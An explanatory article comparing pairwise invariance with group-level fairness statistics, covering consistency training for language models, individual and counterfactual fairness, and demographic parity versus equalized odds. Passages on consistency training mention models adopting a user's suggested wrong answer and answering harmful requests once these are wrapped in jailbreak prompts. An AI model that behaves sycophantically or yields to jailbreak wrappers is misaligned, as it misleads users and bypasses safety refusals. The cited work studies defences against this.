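# Training a model to treat matched inputs alike, or to equalize its average behavior across groups

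## Two ways to tell a model to ignore something

A model is invariant to a feature of its input when changing that feature does not change the model's behavior. For example, a chatbot should give the same answer to a factual question whether or not the user has stated an opinion. A lender's scoring model should not respond to an applicant's name, and a system that reads X-rays should not depend on which hospital's scanner took them. Ordinary training does not ensure invariance, because a model learns to use whatever features predict the right output in its training data, including ones unrelated to the task.

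A developer can train a model to ignore an unwanted feature in two ways. One is to require the same behavior on each pair of inputs that differ only in that feature. The other is to require that some statistic of the model's behavior, such as its error rate, be equal across groups of inputs. A model can meet the group requirement exactly and still change its answer on a large share of individual inputs when only that feature changes.

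### A thousand questions, asked twice

Suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a sentence in which the user endorses a wrong answer. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) built prompts of this kind in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. One question asks what inflation does to saving, and its second version adds "THE ANSWER IS C" although the correct choice is D. Two imaginary models might score as follows.

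| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 800 | 600 |
| Right when asked plainly, wrong with the opinion | 0 | 200 |
| Wrong when asked plainly, right with the opinion | 0 | 200 |
| Wrong both times | 200 | 0 |
| Error rate, plain questions | 20% | 20% |
| Error rate, questions with the opinion | 20% | 20% |

The user's opinion doesn't change either model's error rate. Model A ignores the opinion, assuming its wrong letter stays the same on each of the 200 questions it misses. Model B changes its answer on 400 of 1,000 questions, but its error rate stays the same because the changes cancel out.

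Real models show the pattern too. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant context to a prompt flips individual predictions in ways that aggregate accuracy hides. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) had already counted flips in compressed models, defining a flip as an answer that changes from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, between the original model and its compressed copy. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the count by 20 to 40%.

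Han and colleagues computed both kinds of score on the same paired prompts. Their "biased reasoning rate" is an aggregate gap, calculated as how often the model picks the wrong answer that the user suggested minus how often it picks that answer when nobody suggests it. Their "invariance rate" is the share of pairs on which the two answers match. After training with their method, three models had gaps of 1 to 3 percentage points and invariance rates above 88%, so the answers could still differ on nearly 12% of pairs even though the gap had almost closed. The two scores measure slightly different things, because a switch between two answers that the user never mentioned lowers the invariance rate without changing the gap.

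### Three strengths of requirement

The *cue* is the feature of the input that the model should ignore, here the user's opinion. *Paired inputs* are two inputs that differ only in the cue. For language models, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, call the version without the cue the *clean* prompt and the version with it the *wrapped* prompt. A *group* is the set of all inputs that share a value of the cue, so the 1,000 clean prompts form one group and the 1,000 wrapped prompts another. (In reinforcement learning "group" often means something else, namely the several answers that a model samples for a single prompt.)

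A *stochastic policy* is a model that samples its output from a distribution that depends on the input. Most language models in use are stochastic policies, so they can give different answers to the same question. Here xᵢ is the clean version of question i, xᵢ′ is the wrapped version, and p(a | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives answer a to the clean version. A developer can require invariance at three strengths.

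**Same-sample matching** is the strictest. The model draws one answer to each version, and the two must be identical:

yᵢ = yᵢ′ for every question i, where yᵢ comes from p(· | xᵢ) and yᵢ′ from p(· | xᵢ′)

Model A passes on all 1,000 questions and Model B on 600. When the two draws are independent, the chance that they match on question i is the sum of p(a | xᵢ) × p(a | xᵢ′) over all answers a.

**Per-input distribution matching** drops the comparison of single draws and compares probabilities:

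p(a | xᵢ) = p(a | xᵢ′) for every question i and every answer a

A third model shows why this needs its own name. On every question, Model C gives the right answer with probability 0.8 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.2, whether or not the user has stated an opinion. The opinion has no influence on Model C, which satisfies the equation exactly. Yet two sampled answers to the same question agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so a developer who compares single answers should expect about 320 mismatches in 1,000, not far below Model B's 400.

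*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared how often closed commercial models changed their answers when the options were reordered with how often they did so when the question was repeated unchanged. The two rates were about equal. Reordering produced more changes than repetition, by more than statistical uncertainty could explain, in only one model, gpt-6-luna. Without the repeat, a reader would have attributed most of the changes to the new order.

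**Distribution-level invariance** is the weakest of the three. It compares the groups after pooling all their inputs, either on one statistic or on the whole distribution of outputs. For the error rate:

(1/1000) Σᵢ p(wrong | xᵢ) = (1/1000) Σᵢ p(wrong | xᵢ′)

All three models pass, with 0.2 on each side. Same-sample matching and per-input distribution matching are both forms of *instance-level invariance*, because each must hold for every pair.

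### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

Trained models rarely achieve exact equality, so developers measure the distance between output distributions and try to shrink it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.8 when asked plainly and 0.5 when the user pushes a wrong answer. Call the first distribution P = (0.8, 0.2) and the second Q = (0.5, 0.5).

*KL divergence* averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighting each outcome by its probability under the first distribution:

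KL(P, Q) = Σₐ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)]

Here that is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. The result is zero only when the distributions are equal. Swapping them gives about 0.22, so the order matters. Han and colleagues put the wrapped distribution first. The model answers the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy given only the clean prompt scores that answer token by token.

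*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In the example, that event is "the answer is wrong", which has probability 0.2 under P and 0.5 under Q. Total variation always lies between 0 and 1, whereas KL divergence is infinite if the second distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under the first.

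*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, asks which function, out of a chosen class, has the most different averages under the two distributions, and reports that difference. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed it as a test of whether two samples come from different distributions. The usual formula relies on a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two outputs are:

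MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)]

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ from Q. Let the kernel be 1 when two outcomes are the same and 0 otherwise. The terms are then 0.68, 0.5 and 2 × 0.5, so MMD² = 0.18. Each term is an average over pairs of samples, so a developer can estimate MMD without knowing the model's probabilities. The choice of kernel matters, though. As *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) notes, some kernels give zero for distributions that differ. Multiplying two numerical scores together is one such kernel, since it compares only their means: a model that always scores 0.5 and a model that scores 0 or 1 with equal chance come out identical.

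### Adding the requirement to a loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. The standard way to ask for invariance is to add a second term with a weight λ:

total loss = task loss + λ × invariance term

The two targets differ in where the averaging happens. For an instance-level term, the developer measures the distance within each pair and then averages the distances, while for a distribution-level term, the developer averages the outputs within each group and then measures one distance. Using total variation over right and wrong answers as the distance, Model B scores 0.4 on the instance-level term, because the distance is 1 on 400 questions and 0 on the other 600. It scores 0 on the distribution-level term, so training would have nothing to correct.

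*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) writes the instance-level term in general form as the expected distance between some function of the model under one version of an input and the same function under another. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer choose each component of this form, namely the perturbation, the part of the model that must agree (output probabilities or internal activations) and the distance. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) also gives a version without λ, in which full consistency is a hard constraint on training.

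The size of λ means little by itself because it depends on the units of the distance. Irpan and colleagues set λ to 1 when training on output tokens and to 0.0001 when training on internal activations, where even small gradients can cause large changes in behavior.

The task loss has to stay in the sum, because a model that answers "C" to everything is perfectly invariant by all three definitions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, point out that giving everyone the same distribution over outcomes always satisfies their fairness condition. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) trains software agents to act alike when the description of their tools changes. As a further precaution, it adds the consistency term to the loss rather than the reward, so that an agent cannot earn reward by acting consistently instead of correctly.

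A distribution-level term can make a model worse even when the task loss is present. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, analyze a penalty equal to the variance of the average risk (the negative of the reward) across types of prompt. To illustrate the problem with error rates instead of risks, suppose a model errs on 10% of clean prompts and 30% of wrapped ones. The average is 0.2 and the variance is 0.01, so with a penalty weight of λ = 10 the total loss is 0.3. A model that errs on 25% of both has a total loss of 0.25. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the model worse on clean prompts. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues hold the score on the more trustworthy type of prompt fixed and let the penalty move only the others.

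### Two confusions in wording

"Distributional" has two meanings in this literature. It can refer to the output probabilities for one input, such as the 0.8 and 0.2 that Model C assigns on a single question, or to outputs pooled over many inputs, such as Model A's 800 right and 200 wrong answers. Matching distributions is an instance-level requirement in the first sense and a group-level requirement in the second. Dwork and colleagues use both senses. Their classifier maps each individual to a distribution over outcomes, and their main condition is that the distance between two individuals' distributions can't exceed the dissimilarity between the individuals. Two people who count as identical for the task must therefore get the same distribution, which is per-input distribution matching. They define a group's outcomes by averaging its members' distributions.

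"Instance-level" is also ambiguous. In object detection, an instance is a single object within an image. In *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) distinguish image-level shift, such as changes in style and illumination, from instance-level shift, such as changes in an object's appearance and size. They reduce both by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart while training the detector to make that classifier fail. This matches populations of features and needs no paired images, so even their instance-level component is a distribution-level method under the definitions above. Pres and colleagues use the term in another way, to distinguish ordinary answers from a model's descriptions of its own behavior.

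### Where the two camps part

If every question appears in both groups, equal probabilities on every pair guarantee equal averages, but equal averages do not guarantee equal probabilities on every pair, as Model B shows. Groups of people, however, do not consist of matched copies. Dwork and colleagues show that treating similar individuals similarly guarantees equal outcomes across two groups only when the groups are similar in makeup. When they are not, a developer may have to choose between the two targets. The causal version of the instance-level target, which requires that the output would not have changed had the cue been different, raises further questions about what a matched copy of a person would be.

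The two camps also worry about different failures. Defenders of pairwise matching point to the 400 changed answers that don't show up in Model B's averages. Defenders of group statistics, which include the fairness criteria demographic parity and equalized odds, care about harm to a group as a whole. A test that swaps only a name can miss that harm if the model relies on a postcode that correlates with the name. Africa and Mani note that "consistency is not the same as correctness", and Model A meets both targets even though it gets the same 200 questions wrong every time.

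The two methods also differ in how they treat randomness. Same-sample matching penalizes Model C for variation unrelated to the cue, and the surest way to satisfy it is to stop varying responses. Irpan and colleagues suspect a mild form of this in their own results, where training on specific output tokens may have made the model's responses less varied.

What works in practice depends heavily on whether matched pairs are available. Pairs of prompts take almost no effort to make. Han and colleagues made 14,222 training pairs from 4,998 questions by inserting statements such as "I think it's B". But no one can produce the same loan applicant with a different upbringing, or a photograph of the same street in a different city, so a developer who wants invariance in these cases often has only the group averages to work with.

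## The case for matching behavior on each pair of inputs

Defenders of pairwise matching want a guarantee about how each person is treated. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) points out that a group statistic guarantees an individual very little. A person who fares badly under it knows only that someone in another group also fared badly, or that someone in their own group fared well.

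### The similarity condition

Dwork and colleagues gave that guarantee its standard form. Let M(x) be the distribution over outcomes that their classifier gives person x, and let d(x, y), usually between 0 and 1, be how different two people are for the task at hand. For every pair of people,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is a distance between distributions. If D is total variation and there are only two outcomes, it is simply the gap between the two people's chances. Suppose Ana and Ben apply for a loan and the distance between them is 0.1. If the lender approves Ana with probability 0.7, it must approve Ben with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8.

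Within those limits the lender can still pursue profit. Suppose it expects to earn $100 by lending to Ana and to lose $60 by lending to Ben. Without the condition, it would approve Ana and reject Ben. Under the condition, its best policy is to approve Ana always and Ben 90% of the time, for an expected profit of $46. If the expected loss on Ben were $150, the best policy would be to reject Ben and approve Ana only 10% of the time. The condition limits the gap between their approval probabilities, and the lender can meet it by raising Ben's or lowering Ana's. Finding the best policy for a whole population is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

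The classifier has to be randomized to meet this condition. A fixed cut-off on a credit score violates it, because two applicants just on either side of the cut-off get opposite outcomes with certainty, so the total variation distance between their outcome distributions is 1. The chance of approval has to rise gradually with the score.

Total variation allows large relative differences in the probabilities of rare outcomes. At a distance of 0.1, Ana could have a 1% chance of a fraud investigation and Ben an 11% chance. Dwork and colleagues also consider a stricter measure based on ratios. At the same distance, neither person's probability of any outcome could be more than e^0.1, or about 1.105, times the other's, so Ben's chance could be at most about 1.1%.

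With either measure, the guarantee still holds after later processing. The paper's motivating case was an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 categories, which Capital One used to decide which credit card to show them. If the sorting satisfies the condition, so does anything the card company does based on the category alone.

### Equal rates, unfair treatment

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires each outcome to occur at the same rate in every group. Dwork and colleagues reject it as a general definition of fairness, citing cases in which the rates match but individuals are plainly treated unfairly. The numbers below are added for illustration.

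In the "self-fulfilling prophecy" example, a firm receives 1,000 applications from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and interviews 10% of each. It invites the 100 strongest majority applicants but deliberately chooses ten unqualified minority applicants, who do badly. The firm then cites their record as a reason to stop considering minority applicants. An auditor who checks interview rates finds nothing wrong. A careless firm could build a similar record by picking its ten minority interviewees at random. The similarity condition rules out both policies, because the strongest minority applicants resemble the strongest majority applicants and must have nearly the same chance of an interview.

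In "subset targeting", an advertiser shows an offer to 10% of each group, but it picks people who are likely to want the product in one group and people who almost certainly don't want it in the other. Interested members of the second group never see the offer, and anyone who clicks on the ad almost certainly belongs to the first group.

Parity for a group doesn't protect its subgroups either. Suppose 5% of people with HIV have AIDS, and an advertising network puts everyone with AIDS in one category with 5% of HIV-negative people. The category contains the same share of both groups, so parity holds. An advertiser who refuses to serve that category turns away everyone with AIDS and loses only a little of its other business.

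Ignoring group membership can also cause harm. For example, the most talented students in one community might go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while students in the rest of society do the reverse. An employer looking for talent who recruits finance graduates at equal rates from both populations will then hire the wrong people from that community. A good similarity measure would place the community's engineers close to everyone else's financiers, so two people can be alike for the task even if their records look quite different.

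These cases count most against demographic parity. Equalized odds compares people with the same true label, so it would detect the problem at the firm that interviews unqualified applicants, provided someone had recorded who was qualified. It helps less when errors in opposite directions cancel within a group, as they do for Model B in the previous section.

### Who decides which people are alike

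The similarity condition can't be applied until someone decides how to measure the distances. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, give this as the reason individual fairness is less common than group fairness in applied work, since group measures need only outcomes and group labels. They also warn that distances can perpetuate past injustices. If past discrimination lowered one group's incomes, a measure based on income will treat its members as different from equally reliable borrowers in other groups, and a model can then treat them worse while still satisfying the condition.

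Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the distance function, which they call the metric, is among the hardest parts of their framework. They reply that institutions already rely on such measures. Lenders use credit scores, and colleges combine grades with test results. Some admissions offices already adjust their measures by adding points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. Dwork and colleagues want these measures made public, so that a regulator could impose one, a civil rights organization could propose one, and anyone could argue for changes. They expect machine learning to help with distances within a group, but think comparisons across groups may need human judgment.

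Any lender who ranks applicants has already decided who resembles whom, which is a good answer to the charge that the framework invents a new burden. But it doesn't show that people will agree on the distances between applicants. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, follow earlier philosophical work in holding that who counts as equal for a given task is a normative choice. On that view, people have to make the choice themselves, though data can help them apply it.

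Later researchers have tried to derive the distances from human judgments. Ilvento assumes a fair-minded arbiter who can recognize similarity without having to define it. The arbiter mostly answers questions of the form "is a closer to b or to c?", which people find easier than giving a number. Her method relies on underestimating distances, which is safe because it only makes the condition stricter. Suppose the arbiter places Ana at distance 0.3 from a reference person and Ben at 0.4. By the triangle inequality, Ana and Ben are at least 0.1 apart, so the developer can use 0.1 without overstating the distance between them. Estimating the distances of N people from one reference person takes on the order of N log N comparisons and far fewer numerical questions. The main results assume a single arbiter, or several who agree on everything, even though people disagree about who is similar to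 whom.

Other methods need less human input. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) requires only human judgments of which people are equally deserving, for a small sample of the training data, and allows for those judgments being subjective and noisy. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) describes methods that use no metric and rely on a judge who flags unfair decisions.

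*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent version that allows the arbiters to make mistakes. It uses only three-way comparisons and learns how much each feature, and each combination of features, should count toward the distance. On two synthetic and three real datasets, a classifier trained to be fair under the learned metric scored within 1% of its fairness under the true one. But the researchers chose each "true" metric at random and simulated the arbiters' answers from it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a hidden standard of similarity if one exists, but it doesn't test whether real arbiters share one.

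Even with agreed distances, a few awkward pairs can force large changes in a model. For this reason, Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, compare each person's prediction with a weighted average of predictions for similar people. This is less strict than matching each pair, and it identifies people whose predictions differ from those of their neighbors. But like group averages, local averages can hide differences between individuals. A person with a score of 0.5 and two equally weighted neighbors at 0.1 and 0.9 looks perfectly consistent, although each neighbor's score differs from that person's by 0.4. Someone with no similar neighbors also looks perfectly consistent, because the method compares them only with themselves.

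### The decision the same person would have received

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with a version of themselves instead of with someone else. In their account, a decision is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that individual belonged to a different demographic group. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other observed features, U the background factors that nobody observes and Ŷ the prediction. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every alternative value a′,

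P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides of the equation refer to the same person, who has features x and belongs to group a. The equation compares probabilities, so it is a form of per-input distribution matching. Kusner and colleagues mention a stricter version that requires identical outputs, but they don't adopt it, partly because they doubt that independent random noise in a decision is unfair.

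Calculating the right-hand side takes a causal model, a set of equations stating how each feature arises from the others and from U. One of the paper's examples is an insurer that notices who drives red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one group also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. For a numerical example, let A be 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else, let the background factor U be aggressiveness, and let the taste for red cars be X = A + U. If a driver from the group has X = 3, the insurer infers that U = 3 − 1 = 2, then sets A to 0 and recomputes X = 0 + 2 = 2.

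A price based on X alone would fall from 3 to 2, so it is unfair to this driver. A price based on X − A would be 2 in both cases. The insurer therefore has to use group membership to remove its influence, and deleting it from the data would leave the unfairness in place. This remedy depends on the causal structure. If X itself affected the outcome, as in the paper's example of neighborhoods and arrests, an ordinary regression on both A and X would not be fair.

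Changing only the group entry on the driver's form reverses both results. With X held at 3, the price based on X stays the same and passes the test, while the price based on X − A rises from 2 to 3 and fails. Some researchers define the counterfactual person this way, with every other feature unchanged, and Benítez-Peña and colleagues treat that definition as a special case of the similarity condition. The definition leaves out the effects of group membership on other features. As *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) explains, a loan applicant of the other gender would probably have had a different income as well, because prejudice affects job opportunities.

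The moral argument, as *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) summarizes it, is that group membership should not cause the decision in any individual case. Equal averages don't guarantee this. Kusner and colleagues consider a rule under which changing everyone's group would leave the average decision unchanged, but half of the people could still suffer strong discrimination while the other half benefited from it. A defender of the rule who claims that harms and benefits are not canceling out in this way also needs a causal model, because the claim is about what would have happened to individuals if their group had been different.

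Kusner and colleagues also distrust the labels that some group criteria assume are correct. Police records show who was arrested, and police make more arrests in neighborhoods they patrol heavily. Equalizing a model's error rates against those records would not correct for the difference in policing. To build a counterfactually fair model, developers would try to estimate that difference and remove its effect.

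In their main demonstration, the researchers predict the first-year grades of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools from earlier grades and an entrance exam, both of which they believe race and sex have biased. They assume a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, that is independent of race and sex, and they predict from an estimate of it. The typical error (root mean squared) was 0.929, against 0.873 for a model that used every feature and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. A second fair model, which made stronger assumptions, had an error of 0.918. The fair models' errors were therefore 5 to 6% higher than that of the model using every feature, measured against first-year grades that the researchers regard as biased too.

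Simulating each student with a different race shifted the predictions of both ordinary models. But the simulation assumed that the researchers' own causal model was true, which no data could fully confirm. Infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, and even experiments on every variable would not show which set is right. The approach with the weakest assumptions uses only features that the protected attribute doesn't influence, and there are often few or none. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must still choose which imagined worlds count as close to the actual one. Counterfactual fairness therefore replaces a dispute about distances with one about causes, but it makes the assumptions explicit, and some of them can be tested.

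### What a pair gives a developer

For prompts, the argument for pairs is more practical, and the developer needs no causal model to produce the second member of a pair. A reply that agrees with the user may look reasonable by itself. Pres and colleagues argue that many failures of language models show up only when someone compares answers to related inputs, and that the comparison often needs no outside source of truth. Pairs can also express requirements other than sameness. For example, a model that accepts a statement as true should call a contradictory statement false.

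The comparison can be very precise. In the method of Han and colleagues, the training signal for each token (a word or part of a word) is

log [model's probability given the wrapped prompt / frozen copy's probability given the clean prompt]

Suppose the user pushes answer C, and the model writes "C" with probability 0.6, compared with 0.05 for the copy. The signal is log(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5. It is zero for a token that is equally likely in both cases. The developer can therefore see which words the cue made more likely in each example, whereas a gap between group averages is one number for a whole batch.

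Pairs also save the work of writing correct answers. Irpan and colleagues use the model's own response to the clean prompt as the target for the wrapped one. They note that fixed sets of model answers become outdated when the developer's guidelines change, and that answers from an older, weaker model can make a newer one worse. When the targets come from the current model, a new refusal policy or tone on clean prompts carries over to the wrapped prompts. In a blog post about the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues suggest that alignment may sometimes be less about saying exactly the right thing than about "saying the same thing across situations".

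All this assumes that the model already behaves well on one input in the pair. For their jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when they were wrapped in a jailbreak prompt, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples. They acknowledge that the method strengthens good behavior the model already has but doesn't teach new good behavior. The prompt that produces the good behavior can also be the longer one. To make models mention safety risks, Han and colleagues gave a frozen copy of the model a prompt containing the relevant safety fact, then trained the model to respond as if its own prompt contained that fact.

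The similarity objection also applies to prompts, because whoever writes a pair has declared the two prompts equivalent. Irpan and colleagues give an example of a wrapped prompt in which the question of what 2 + 2 equals follows a statement that a math expert usually answers (B). The model should clearly ignore the expert there. But on a hard problem an expert's opinion is evidence, and training a model to give the same answer with and without it would teach the model to ignore evidence.

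## The case for equalizing statistics across groups

To compare groups, a developer needs only a record of which group each input belongs to and what the model did with it, and never has to declare that two particular inputs are equivalent. Defenders of this approach also argue that some kinds of unfairness exist only in the model's aggregate behavior, and that for many questions no truly matched pair of inputs exists.

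### Two criteria and their aims

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans. Of these, 800 in Group 1 and 500 in Group 2 would repay. Two imaginary lenders, P and E, approve the following numbers of applicants.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Would default | 200 | 500 |
| Lender P approves, among those who would repay | 640 (80%) | 475 (95%) |
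| Lender P approves, among those who would default | 10 (5%) | 175 (35%) |
| Lender P approves in total | 650 (65%) | 650 (65%) |
| Lender E approves, among those who would repay | 720 (90%) | 450 (90%) |
| Lender E approves, among those who would default | 40 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| Lender E approves in total | 760 (76%) | 550 (55%) |

*Demographic parity* requires the same approval rate in each group:

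P(approved | Group 1) = P(approved | Group 2)

Lender P meets this standard by approving 65% of applicants in each group. The aim is to share an opportunity evenly between the groups, whatever the reasons for their difference in repayment.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed *equalized odds* instead. It requires equal approval rates among people with the same true outcome:

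P(approved | Group 1, would repay) = P(approved | Group 2, would repay)

P(approved | Group 1, would default) = P(approved | Group 2, would default)

Lender E meets both equations. A looser version, *equal opportunity*, keeps only the equation for people who would repay, so that they have the same chance of a loan in either group.

Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out even perfectly accurate lending decisions. A lender who could foresee every outcome would approve 800 people in Group 1 and 500 in Group 2, which violates parity but satisfies equalized odds. They also argue that equalized odds gives lenders a reason to collect better data. A lender with little data on a small group may otherwise find it cheapest to reject most of its members. Under equalized odds, poor predictions for one group force the lender to treat every group as if its predictions were equally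 poor for all of them.

### Harms that appear only in totals

*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón et al., 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, distinguishes two kinds of discrimination in UK equality law. Direct discrimination is treating similarly placed people differently because of a characteristic such as age. Indirect discrimination is applying a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage. The workbook's example is a job advertisement that asks for native English speakers.

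Suppose a model accepts only native speakers, who make up 90 of 100 British applicants and 10 of 100 foreign applicants. Changing only the nationality on an application doesn't change the decision, so a test that swaps nationalities detects no problem. The harm is the gap between the 90% and 10% acceptance rates. The causal test of Kusner and colleagues could detect it by also changing the applicant's native language, but only with a causal model that links language to nationality.

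Some legal rules of thumb are based on such gaps. Hardt and colleagues describe an earlier proposal, based on the "80% rule" in legal writing, that flags a group whose selection rate is at most 80% of another's. Lender E's rate for Group 2 is 72% of its rate for Group 1, so this test would flag Group 2.

Other goals are inherently about proportions. If someone asks an image generator for a picture of a doctor, either a man or a woman is acceptable. A developer may still object if 990 of 1,000 pictures show men, and no rule about a single picture can express that objection. Quotas on generated text serve the same kind of goal.

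### Working from existing records

Group statistics can be computed from one output per input. For a yes-or-no decision, equalized odds depends on eight counts, one for each combination of two groups, two outcomes and two decisions. Once outcomes are known, a lender's records contain all eight, and an outside auditor can check them without seeing the model or running it again.

Hardt and colleagues demonstrated this on 301,536 credit scores from 2003. The scoring formula is proprietary, and they worked from the size of each racial group, its distribution of scores and its default rate at each score. These statistics were enough to find approval rules that met either criterion, without any retraining. Training methods can use unpaired data too. MinDiff penalizes gaps between groups' score distributions, and domain-adversarial training, which Chen and colleagues used for object detection, matches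 features across unpaired images.

Group criteria also let a model treat individuals differently for legitimate reasons. They allow a fixed cut-off on a credit score, which the similarity condition forbids, and they don't require anyone to decide how similar two applicants are. Equalized odds allows groups to have different approval rates, as at Lender E, if the difference comes from the share of applicants in each group who would repay.

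But records like these can't show why scores differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two cases. In one, a lender adjusts scores using a stand-in for race, such as the languages an applicant speaks at home. In the other, the lender uses only income, which differs by race but directly determines who repays. Using language looks much more like profiling than using income does. Yet the scores, groups and outcomes have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases, so any test based only on those three quantities must give the same result for both lenders. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend using their criterion to find problems that need investigation, and warn against treating it as proof of fairness.

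### The same person in another group

Nobody can observe the same applicant as a member of two groups. Kusner and colleagues propose using a causal model to infer how the applicant would be treated in the other group. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that asking this question is confused.

Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments the gap disappeared, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. A causal analyst draws an arrow from sex to admission and a second path through choice of department. To measure discrimination, the analyst asks what would happen if an applicant's sex changed while the department stayed fixed. This assumes *modularity*, meaning that someone could alter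 one arrow without disturbing the others.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption for social categories, comparing sex with religion. Believing in the resurrection and attending Sunday Mass are part of what Catholicism is, rather than effects of being Catholic. If all Catholics began attending Saturday services at a synagogue, the meaning of "Catholic" would change, but a modular diagram would still represent it as the same category with the same other effects.

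In the same way, they argue, the expectation that men do mathematics is part of what it means to be a man in our society. Without such patterns, sex would be a trait like attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected people for their earlobes would be irrational and perhaps cruel, but this would not be wrong in the special way that sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no social meaning. An analyst who removes the social patterns to isolate "sex on its own" therefore also removes what made the treatment discriminatory.

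This is a serious objection to defining discrimination by a counterfactual, but a weaker one to using paired prompts. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can tell an employer that a candidate is Catholic but skips Mass, and then observe the decision. They deny that the result isolates the effect of Catholicism. A developer testing whether a word in a prompt changes a model's advice doesn't need to isolate such a general effect.

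Pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender are easy to make. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 of them in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. Deciding whether the difference matters for a correct response was harder, so they labeled every pair following a policy they developed with experts.

The criticism also applies to group statistics. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann complain that fairness researchers in general seldom ask what a group is. The admission rates of 44% for men and 35% for women can be calculated without imaginary applicants, but anyone judging them must decide whether to compare men and women overall or within departments. That decision depends on whether the pattern of applications is a neutral fact about the applicants or part of the unfairness.

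### When groups should get different answers

Even where matched pairs exist, giving both inputs the same answer may be wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of the US military draft, which applies to men but not women. They define *difference awareness* as a model's ability to treat groups differently where the context calls for it.

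Eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each test whether a model distinguishes between groups only when it should. Half the questions call for a distinction, and half call for equal treatment. In one question, a clothing store bans headwear, and the model must say whether the store could refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap or a hijab. US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, so it treats the two items differently. The difference-awareness score is the share of correct answers on questions that call for a distinction, and guessing earns about 0.33.

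Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. Two models that scored 0.95 or higher on popular benchmarks of that kind rarely scored above 0.75 on the researchers' new benchmarks. Prompts telling a model to avoid bias usually reduced its difference awareness. For instance, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was.

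Newer models still do badly on some of these questions. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports GPT-5.5's difference-awareness scores across 22 combinations of prompt wording. The scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.79 on legal questions, but only from 0.14 to 0.40 on questions about which of two assumptions would be more harmful.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models can often recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They asked each model whether group membership should matter before asking it for a decision. On the four benchmarks that involve value judgments, this gave the best difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. Supplying the correct answer to the first question didn't always improve the decision,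 so recognizing a difference is only part of the difficulty.

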